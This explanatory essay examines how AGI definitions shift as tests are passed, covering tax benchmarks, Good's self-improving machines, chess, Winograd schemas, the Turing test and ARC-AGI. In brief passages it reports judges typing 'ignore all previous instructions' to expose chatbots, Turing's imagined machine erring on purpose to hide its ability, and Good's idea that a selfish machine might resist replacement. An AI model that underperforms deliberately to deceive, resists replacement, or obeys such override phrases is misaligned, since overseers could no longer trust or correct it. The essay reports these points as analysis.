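# How definitions of AGI shift as capabilities arrive, and whether AI that redesigns itself would make them obsolete

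## What a definition of artificial general intelligence has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability comparable to a human's. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else. People who use the term agree on little beyond that. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Both verdicts can be correct about the same system because the definitions have different requirements.

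### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997). *Nanotechnology and International Security* argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off unstable arms races, and Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wanted a term for AI that could run a war economy without people. The paper's definition covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that can work wherever in industry or the military "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Such systems had to be able to replace people at jobs like running a mine or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

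Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term, and it spread from a second coinage around 2002. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were then editing a book by researchers who hoped to build machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel said in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that "Real AI" was a problem because narrow AI is real AI too. One of the book's chapters, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), gives the forthcoming book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, which contains both names. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some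 years later.

The term "AI" had become too broad. The founders of the field had meant the whole of human intelligence by it, but by 2000 it also covered chess programs and spam filters. Researchers with the original ambition were out of fashion. Goertzel told Musser that if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI", but Goertzel and Pennachin saw two problems with that term. Its opposite, "weak AI", is needlessly insulting to systems like the chess computer Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for the claim that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

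Goertzel did not think the new term was precise either. No real system is good at everything, so "general" can only be a matter of degree, and nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means. That vagueness was tolerable in the name of a research programme, but it becomes a problem once people want to know whether AGI has arrived, because someone then has to set a threshold that the name doesn't include. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point."

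The name also leaves open whether AGI must be highly skilled as well as broad. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate, yet people could ask them to do almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes that AGI arrived with language models. Many others now use "AGI" for a system that is both broad and better than people, which is a much stricter standard.

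### Five choices, and one tax return

Anyone who wants a definition that can be checked has to make five choices:

- which tasks count;
- who the human comparison is;
- how well, and how reliably, the system must do the tasks;
- what resource budget it gets, meaning computing power, time, data and tools;
- where the system ends, that is, whether the verdict is about the model alone or the model together with its memory and tools.

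Preparing an income tax return is a good example because it is a familiar chore with a checkable answer, and researchers have built several benchmarks around it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems.

A definition of AGI has to specify which tasks it covers, and even "preparing a tax return" is several jobs. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) divides it into collecting the documents, entering the information into tax software, and calculating the return, and tests only the calculation. Models were given every relevant fact about 51 fairly simple, invented US households. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of the returns right. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a newer benchmark from Columbia University, tests more of the job. The AI gets some of the facts and an empty workbook, and has to notice what is missing and ask a simulated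 taxpayer, who answers only the specific question asked. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 filled in every key field correctly in 64.0% of cases. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them does not measure progress. Neither benchmark requires finding lost paperwork. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* covers corporate tax, where the work is mostly legal research, so a high score on it would be little evidence that an AI could track down a household's missing forms.

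The choice of human comparison changes the verdict even more. Bock and colleagues compared models with conventional tax software, which sets the bar at 100%, and every model failed. People set a lower standard, but how much lower depends on which people are chosen. Reviewers for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, checked 133 returns that trained volunteers had prepared in 2025 and found 127 accurate, or about 96% after weighting. Paid preparers appear far less accurate. For *Paid Tax Return Preparers*, undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) visited 19 of them in 2014, and two calculated the correct refund. GAO warns that results from so small a sample do not generalize. But Accounting Today's *Mystery shoppers find widespread problems at tax preparers* reports on 53 more recent visits, and in one scenario every preparer claimed the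 wrong kind of dependent.

The best model on TaxLab, Claude Fable 5.1, reached the right final outcome in 81.8% of cases, which is worse than the volunteers but much better than GAO's nineteen. The comparison is rough because the returns differed, but "human level" at this task could apparently mean anything from about 10% to 96%.

A definition also has to settle what standard counts as success. Bock and colleagues scored the same set of tax returns from Gemini 2.5 Pro at 32% if every line they checked had to match exactly, 52% if each line could be off by $5, and 81% if they counted correct lines instead of correct returns. Much of the gap between the first two figures arises because the IRS requires taxpayers with incomes below $100,000 to look up their tax in a printed table. In one case, Claude Opus 4 calculated the tax on $26,000 for a head of household as 10% of the first $16,550 plus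 12% of the remaining $9,450, which is $2,789. The arithmetic is correct, but the table has a single entry for all incomes from $26,000 to $26,050, which is $2,792. Further testing can't settle whether a $3 difference counts as failing to do someone's taxes, because that depends on the standard chosen.

Strict standards are also harder to meet on long tasks. If a model has an independent 92% chance of getting each of a tax return's ten fields right, it gets the whole return right only 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). Real errors cluster, which makes fully correct returns somewhat more likely. On TaxLab, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 made errors on the medical and dental deduction at 5.2 times its average rate. Bock and colleagues also ran each model four times at each setting, and scores fell as they required more consecutive runs to be correct. Stricter standards have a similar effect outside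 tax. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, GPT-6 Astra can handle tasks of about 12 hours on its own at a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes at 80%.

The resource budget matters because it can affect which systems count as AGI. TaxLab limits each case to 30 minutes, and access to IRS documents raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect returns by 7.3 percentage points. On Vals AI's corporate questions, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 77.64%, at about $13 and 29 minutes per question, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 71.93% for 32 cents and 8 minutes. A definition that requires human-level work at any price favors Claude Fable, but one that requires it at a competitive price may well favor Muse Spark. Some researchers would also count the resources used in learning. Joscha Bach, another early figure in the AGI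 community, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet.

Where the system ends is probably the choice that people most often make without noticing. Every test of a model involves a harness, the software around the model that supplies its memory and tools and sets its number of attempts. Vals AI used a harness with five tools, including a calculator and a way to look up statutes by citation. Bock and colleagues had the models calculate unaided, and concluded that they would need help from conventional tax software to produce reliable returns. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were connected to such software, most of its calculation errors should disappear, although the model itself would be unchanged. A definition has to settle whether the AI would then have learned to do taxes. Accountants use the same kind of software, so comparing a model without it to an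 accountant at a computer is not like for like. The harness can also have a large effect on scores. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on a single set of problems varied by up to 37 points depending on the interface.

The tax software does the calculation better than any model or person in this example, but no one would call it generally intelligent. So an AGI definition has to cover many tasks, and its author has to make the other four choices for each one.

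None of these choices is likely to stay fixed, because scores rise. A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems all score so close to the maximum that it can no longer be used to distinguish them. The tax benchmarks are not yet saturated, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that evaluations meant to stay challenging for years now saturate in months. People then write a harder test. If TaxLab saturated, its successor might add state taxes, require ten perfect returns in a row, or cut the time limit to five minutes. Some changes would fill a real gap, as adding state taxes would, since Americans in most states owe them. Others would only set a stricter standard for saying that a machine can prepare a tax return, and a headline score would not show which kind of change had been made.

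### Machines that design machines

The discussion so far has assumed that a system stays the same while someone measures it. The idea that it might change is older than the term AGI. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British statistician I. J. Good sketched a path that starts with a machine as intelligent as a small lizard. He thought that building a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then be mostly a matter of expense, and that one to match the baby Newton would cost only a little more. People could educate that machine, "teach it its own construction", and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science to follow, and his guess for the date was 1978.

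Good (1965) made the argument tighter in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

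Good's machine is better at designing machines by definition, because it is defined as better at everything. Real systems have uneven abilities. One could be excellent at AI research and poor at tax returns, so the loop might start before anything most people would call AGI exists. Another could be broadly human-level and still no better at designing AI than the people who built it.

The ability to design a better machine also does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the standard model of the loop, in which an AI's capability A grows at the rate dA/dt = kAʳ. Growth is slower than exponential when r is below 1 and exponential when r is exactly 1. When r is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which probably nobody in the field takes literally. The paper adds that each trip around the loop takes time, and that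 this runaway growth requires the time per trip to shrink rapidly toward zero. Recent models of this kind often let A stand for computational efficiency, which avoids the question of how to measure intelligence. The mathematics of self-improvement therefore does not supply the measure of intelligence that definitions of AGI lack.

### Four kinds of self-change

"Self-improving AI" can refer to at least four different things, and a tax-filing AI could in principle do all of them.

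An AI is *learning within a task* when it asks the taxpayer about a missing form and uses the answer. Its code and its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) don't change, and it may lose what it learned when the task ends. Huxiu reports that in unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play but kept none of it for later tasks.

After losing marks for a $3 error, the AI rewrites its harness, the code surrounding the model, so that it always consults the IRS table. The improvement persists, although the model itself is unchanged.

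*Changing its own weights or training.* The AI generates thousands of practice tax returns and trains itself on them. This can change its behavior on tasks unrelated to tax, for better or worse, so earlier test results on those tasks may no longer hold.

In *designing a successor*, the AI builds a different system, which need not share any of its code or weights. I. J. Good already distinguished this from self-improvement. He saw that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

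The term "self-redesign" covers the last three and excludes learning within a task, which people also do. An AI that learns within a task is still the AI that someone tested. It is less clear that this holds after self-redesign, and a successor is plainly a different AI.

That leaves two questions. Do definitions of AGI shift as capabilities arrive, so that the standard rises whenever a machine comes close to meeting it? And would a system that can redesign itself make those definitions obsolete, or only the tests based on them?

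## Earlier tests of machine intelligence and what happened when they were passed

People have complained for decades about the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet," a line Douglas Hofstadter quoted in the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979).

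If that is how people behave, they will abandon each definition of AGI as soon as a machine meets it. The best way to check is to look at tests that machines have passed. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, language models solved a set of pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas in 2019, and a chatbot passed a standard version of the Turing test in 2025. Enough people stated their views publicly before and after each test was passed that we can see who changed their minds and why.

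### Chess

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. The programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", and one of them might turn down a game with "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry", as Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter offered this as a personal opinion that might change, but it implies that a machine that can beat everyone at chess is a general intelligence.

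Many people disagreed at the time, in both directions. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, remembered finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1984, a panel of experts could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said as late as 1992 that such machines would remain science fiction, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*.

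IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mostly by calculating the results of possible sequences of moves by both sides. An essay in the Washington Examiner put its speed at 200 million such operations a second. Deep Blue could do almost nothing else. Davis, writing after an earlier match in 1996, pointed out that it could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

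Hofstadter's best-known reaction also dates from that earlier match, which Kasparov won after losing the opening game. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," Hofstadter said in a New York Times story that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He compared it to flying without flapping your wings, since deep thinking is one way to play great chess and engineers had found another. He stopped treating chess as a test of thought about 15 months before a machine beat Kasparov in a match, and he was reacting to how the machine worked at least as much as to the score.

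Reactions to Deep Blue varied. Simon said that it was thinking, because it did not search every possible move but had some sense of where to look. The philosopher John Searle called chess a mathematically trivial game and Deep Blue a "hunk of junk", and said that human intelligence requires consciousness. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, wondered what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested go, or a computer that could fill in a tax form without triggering an audit. Thirty years later, tax returns are an AI benchmark. Kasparov was more impressed than most of the academics. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described a pawn sacrifice by Deep Blue as a first glimpse of artificial intelligence.

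Time's essay on Deep Blue, *How Hard Is Chess?*, gave probably the clearest argument for dropping chess as a test of machine intelligence. People need their minds to do arithmetic, but nobody thinks a calculator has a mind, so we conclude that arithmetic can be done without one. The essay drew the same conclusion about chess.

In 1996 Hofstadter said that music and literature had emotional depths that chess lacked, and that a computer creating either "at an artistic level" would be terrible. He then tried something close to that test at the Eastman School of Music, where a pianist played the audience two mazurkas, a little-known one by Chopin and one by a program called EMI. Many of the listeners, including music faculty, took EMI's for the real Chopin. Hofstadter went on criticizing language models for years, but by 2023 he had reversed himself, as shown by the interview excerpts in *Douglas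 Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) reports that he feared what was coming for humanity, and that he traced this worry to a series of systems, starting with Deep Blue, that had reached goals he once thought unattainable. The person most often quoted for downgrading chess thus came to treat the chess result as an early warning, which is the opposite of the AI effect.

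### Winograd schemas

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a test that they hoped would be harder to game than conversation. It uses Winograd schemas, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In their standard example, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase "because it's too big", and the program has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. The answer is the trophy, or the suitcase if "big" is replaced with "small". The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who published the first example in 1972.

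The flip is meant to defeat shortcuts. A program that ignores the changed word, for instance by always choosing the first noun, will get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. Since a contestant sees only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, that strategy scores about 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque and colleagues also excluded pairs that word association could solve. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is unsuitable because racecars and speed go together in any large collection of text. They called the remaining schemas "Google-proof" and thought that access to a huge body of English would probably not help much, but it turned out to be what helped.

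They were more careful about what a pass would mean. They considered claiming that anything that answered correctly was almost certainly thinking in the full sense, but settled for the weaker claim that it would be doing something we would say shows thinking in people. But they also believed that a program would need common sense about space, time, emotions and much else to pass, and that turned out to be wrong.

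Several people warned the creators of the Winograd Schema Challenge about its limits. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) is a first-hand account, since Davis and his coauthor Leora Morgenstern helped to create the challenge and Vid Kocijan was the graduate student who first came close to beating it. Hofstadter emailed Davis in February 2011 to predict that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow problem "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". In 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the creators whether success on the schemas alone would really convince them that a program was intelligent. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably crack the challenge, given the resources.

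At first, machines seemed far from passing the test. The best of six systems in a 2016 competition got 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions. Then Kocijan's team reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% in November. People score around 95%. The successful method was to take a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text and train it further on pronoun puzzles.

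Kocijan and colleagues concluded that models had beaten the test but still lacked common sense. Part of their evidence was that other researchers had found 37 of the 273 sentences to be solvable by word association after all. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired. A model can pick the roof simply because people write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. Another group changed the training, the scoring and the form of the task to close off shortcuts like this, and the models' scores dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues also admitted that they had been wrong to assume a machine would need common sense to work out what "it" refers to just because people use it to do so.

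### The Turing test

The Turing test is the oldest and most debated of the three. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman answer typed questions, and an interrogator tries to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Most later versions just require the interrogator to tell a machine from a person.

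Turing treated success in the imitation game as sufficient, but not necessary, for a machine to count as thinking. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose because it thinks so differently from a person. But if a machine can play the game well, he wrote, "we need not be troubled by this objection". The machine would also have to hide its strengths. In one of his sample exchanges, the respondent pauses for 30 seconds over an addition and then gets it wrong by 100, presumably on purpose.

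Turing never set a pass mark for his test. The one many people remember, fooling 30% of judges in five minutes, comes from his forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. In the same paragraph, he forecast that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Tesler's theorem, which holds that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet, implies that people would keep disputing that machines think.

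Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run some of the most careful modern versions of the Turing test. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they found that GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for actual humans. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the figures were 54% and 67%. The judge in the 2024 study talked to only one partner, either a person or a machine, which is easier for the machine because the judge has no real person to compare it with.

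Jones and Bergen (2025) corrected this in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge held two text conversations at once on a split screen, one with a person and one with an AI, and after five minutes had to pick the human. The 284 participants were either undergraduates or paid workers from the website Prolific, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. Some of the models got only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, plus some background information. Others also got the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, rarely writes more than a few words and does not pretend to know much about the world. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

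| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human much more often than they picked the actual human, but only when its prompt gave it a persona. Whether the model passed alone or together with its prompt depends on what counts as part of the system, which every definition of AGI also has to settle. Jones and Bergen think the distinction doesn't matter, because developers could train the same behavior into the model.

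The five-minute games were short, with a median of eight messages. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre to see how the other side reacted, or typed something like "ignore all previous instructions", but few did either. Levesque and colleagues had already complained in 2012 that five minutes was not nearly enough to get through the jokes and canned small talk at the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition. Jones and Bergen agree that longer games, expert judges or rewards for correct answers might give different results.

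ELIZA, a 1960s program with no understanding, scored 27% with the Prolific workers, which is the best reason not to treat 30% as a pass mark. Some judges picked it as the human because it was rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

Careless judging can't account for GPT-4.5's result, because it would push every score toward 50%, and GPT-4.5 got 73%. It did beat the people it was up against at seeming human. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of "humanlikeness" rather than a direct test of intelligence. They found that judges were especially accurate when they chose a witness as the human because it did *not* know something. In 1950 a machine was most likely to give itself away through stupidity, but by 2025 it could do so by knowing too much.

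Hardly anyone took this to mean that machines could now think. The pass "barely made the news", according to *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, which Scientific American published that November.

### Is the AI effect real?

This record partly supports the AI effect, the claim that people change their standards for intelligence once machines meet them. All three tests now count for much less as evidence of intelligence than their supporters once hoped, but many of the people in this record didn't change their standards. Searle required consciousness, which no chess result could have met, so it would be strange to accuse him of changing his standard. Davis thought the chess prediction was wrong when it was new, and critics were already calling the Turing test too easy in the 1960s. After a machine passes a test, people who never believed in the test have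 a new reason to say so, and their objections can be mistaken for its supporters changing their minds.

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess, and the Winograd group changed theirs about their own challenge. Both openly said they had been wrong and explained how. Simon and Kasparov readily credited a chess machine with intelligence, or at least a hint of it. Tesler's theorem, taken literally, is now false, because almost everyone calls chatbots AI. Three famous tests are too few to show how common these reactions are.

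When a machine passes a test, someone who called passing *sufficient* for intelligence has much more to explain than someone who called it only a *sign*. Hofstadter tentatively treated beating everyone at chess as sufficient. Turing came closest to a firm commitment, although he was replacing the question of whether machines can think rather than answering it. Levesque and colleagues considered claiming that success on their schemas was sufficient, but backed away from it. Most people who were excited about these tests never said whether they considered passing sufficient or only a sign.

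### Why a pass can stop counting

All three tests are proxies, meaning that they use something measurable to stand in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. How much a pass tells you depends on how easily a system *without* the quality could pass, and Bayes' rule says exactly how much. Suppose you think there is a 0.1 chance that some new system is general, and that a general system would pass the test with probability 0.9. Call the chance that a narrow system passes *q*. Then:

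P(general | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *q*)

Suppose the probability that a system has general ability starts at 0.1. If narrow systems almost never pass, say *q* = 0.01, a pass raises it to 0.09/0.099, or about 0.91, which should nearly convince you. If someone then discovers a narrow route, a way of passing that needs no general ability, *q* might rise to 0.5. The same pass would then raise the probability only to 0.09/0.54, or about 0.17, so you would learn very little from it.

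This calculation doesn't change what "general" means. In 1979 Hofstadter in effect assumed that *q* was close to zero for chess, and Deep Blue showed that it wasn't. Once he knew that, he was right to stop treating chess as proof of general intelligence.

A test can also get worse even if its wording stays the same. Once it becomes famous, people build systems specifically to pass it, and *q* rises. Hofstadter made this point in his email about Winograd schemas.

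Failing a test can still be informative. With *q* at 0.5, failing lowers the probability that a system is AGI from 0.1 to about 0.02. A program that can't work out why a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase is very unlikely to be AGI, though one that can may not be AGI either.

### Telling revision from evasion

The trouble is that this argument is available to everyone, including people who will never accept any result. You can always respond to a pass by deciding that *q* must have been high all along. People may have commercial reasons to shift a standard too, and "intelligence" may be the kind of word whose meaning is permanently in dispute. Rather than guess at motives, it's better to look at the new standard. A revision is justified if the new standard

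- says what the old one missed, ideally by pointing to a system that passes and clearly lacks the quality;
- is on record before the next result comes in;
- names a result that would satisfy it.

Chess does well on the first of these, because Deep Blue played better than Kasparov but couldn't say what checkmate was. Hofstadter also named music and literature long before computers were much good at either. But "at an artistic level" is vague, and he said that music and writing require a soul, which no performance could establish. I think most people would agree that he made up for these faults by later changing his mind in response to the evidence. Saffo's suggestions were flippant but easier to check. One was go, and a program called AlphaGo beat the best human players in the 2010s. Searle's position was consistent, but no machine's behavior could have satisfied it.

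Kocijan and colleagues gave the best explanation of what the Winograd Schema Challenge had missed, but the replacement they suggested is less satisfactory. They proposed larger tasks, such as reading a long document and giving free-form answers to questions about it, or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. They did so before models were good at these things, which counts in the proposal's favor. Today's models do both routinely, but nobody can say whether they meet the suggested standard, because it had no passing score. Kocijan and colleagues doubted that a test could be both easy to grade and definitive. They may be right, but then it's hard to see how anyone could know that a machine had passed. They also wrote that ChatGPT's abilities, even if consistent, would not prove that it was an intelligent agent, but they didn't say what would.

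Critics had objected in print to the Turing test's use of deception and short conversations years before GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen proposed a concrete next step, longer games with expert judges, before anyone had run them. But a win in those games would mostly be stronger evidence that a machine can seem human. Anyone who wants to test intelligence instead has to propose a different test. The response in 2025 was generally indifferent and included no such proposal, which looks to me like evasion, or perhaps just a loss of interest. Benchmark series such as ARC-AGI, whose designers publish a new version when systems catch up with the old one, at least leave a record to check.

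One reply to this is that sceptics may always find a new narrow way to pass a test. Any fixed list of questions has one in principle, since a program could store the answers. The sceptics also have a good record. Kocijan and colleagues say that Hofstadter, Boutilier, Hovy and the others who warned them were all correct.

But the reply becomes harder to defend as a system passes more tests. Levesque and colleagues argued similarly against Searle that a system that produced all the right behavior without understanding would probably not fit in the universe. A simple calculation supports the same point, though less dramatically. Suppose a system has a 0.1 chance of being general before it takes ten different tests. A narrow system has a 0.5 chance of passing each test and a general one has a 0.9 chance, so one pass is weak evidence. If the tests are independent, a narrow system passes all ten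 with probability 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, and a general one with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. Passing all ten therefore raises the chance that the system is general from 0.1 to about 0.98. To resist that conclusion, a sceptic needs either ten separate narrow methods or one that works for every test, and it isn't clear why the latter would count as narrow.

The argument is weakest where it assumes the tests are independent. If a language model was trained on most of the internet, its training data may have included material similar to all ten tests, and a single shortcut, recalling similar examples, could explain several of the passes.

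## How one benchmark series was used up and replaced

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that recalling similar examples would not help solve them. They are the best-documented case of a benchmark whose designers planned its replacement. Three versions have appeared since 2019. The leading models now score close to the maximum on all three, and a fourth is due in early 2027.

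### Learning from three examples

Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can increase it by adding training data or hand-written rules. If one person can prepare a tax return after seeing three examples and another needs three million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it needs less prior knowledge and experience to reach a given level of skill, and if its new tasks differ more from its old ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) restates the matching definition of AGI: a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve novel problems that nobody designed or trained it for.

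The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, was meant to measure that. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, typically three, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the second. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only ideas that children usually pick up before age four, such as what an object is.

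One puzzle in the public training set starts with a 3-by-3 grid in which some squares are colored and the rest are black. The answer is a 9-by-9 grid made of nine blocks, one for each square of the small grid. A block is a copy of the small grid if its matching square is colored, and blank otherwise. The solver has to work out this rule by comparing examples. The next puzzle follows a different rule, so knowing this one doesn't help.

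Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Language models scored far lower, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize is the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark and its competitions.

Cruder programs did better. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the third version. By late 2024, a large collection of low-compute competition entries could together solve 81% of the private puzzles. Nobody thought those entries were generally intelligent, so a high score on version 1 was never strong evidence of AGI by itself.

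### How the grid puzzles ran out

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on version 1 at about $26 per puzzle. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 per puzzle. People did the puzzles for around $5 each. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize couldn't tell how much this had helped because it had not yet tested a version without that training.

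The foundation called the result a genuine breakthrough and said in the same post that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. The foundation had been working on a second version of the benchmark since 2022 and had already started on a third.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules with more steps, so a puzzle took people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The winner of that year's competition scored 24.03%. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, which rules out the big commercial models. Outside the competition, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December, and the startup Poetiq had reached 54% by adding its own software to Gemini 3 Pro, as ARC Prize (2025) reported. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

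The offline entries caught up within the year. In the results of December 4, four teams passed 85%, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with a compressed open model running on four graphics processors. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices rather than any single idea. That is impressive engineering, but a score reached this way partly measures how much work people put into this particular test.

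There is some evidence that the commercial models had also been trained on ARC puzzles. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the convention that 3 means green and 6 means magenta is specific to ARC. The foundation's prompt mentions neither ARC nor the colors, but Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while reasoning about a puzzle.

This doesn't show that Gemini had seen the private puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model can prepare for them without seeing them, by inventing puzzles in the same style, solving them, checking the answers automatically and training on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, any private puzzle is likely to be close to one the model has practiced. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with both grid versions, but could not tell whether it was deliberate or how much of the improvement it explained.

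### A game with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched on March 25, 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Only 25 games are public, and the private games use different mechanics so that practicing on the public ones helps less.

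One game, code-named tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to press keys and watch what changes to find out where they can go, and then learn how the guards and patrols behave. Nine of the 13 people who tried it finished all nine levels.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra learned the same game in a special harness that let it write and run code. Astra began with a program for finding paths through the maze, then added the rules of combat and a model of how the patrols move. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. The human players had no such tools, so this tested Astra together with the code it wrote.

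The official score depends on the number of actions, not just on whether the player wins. For each level,

score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the median number among the people who completed that level. An AI that needs 100 actions where the median person needs 10 gets 1%, and one that needs twice as many as the person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating people. Thinking is free: a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves.

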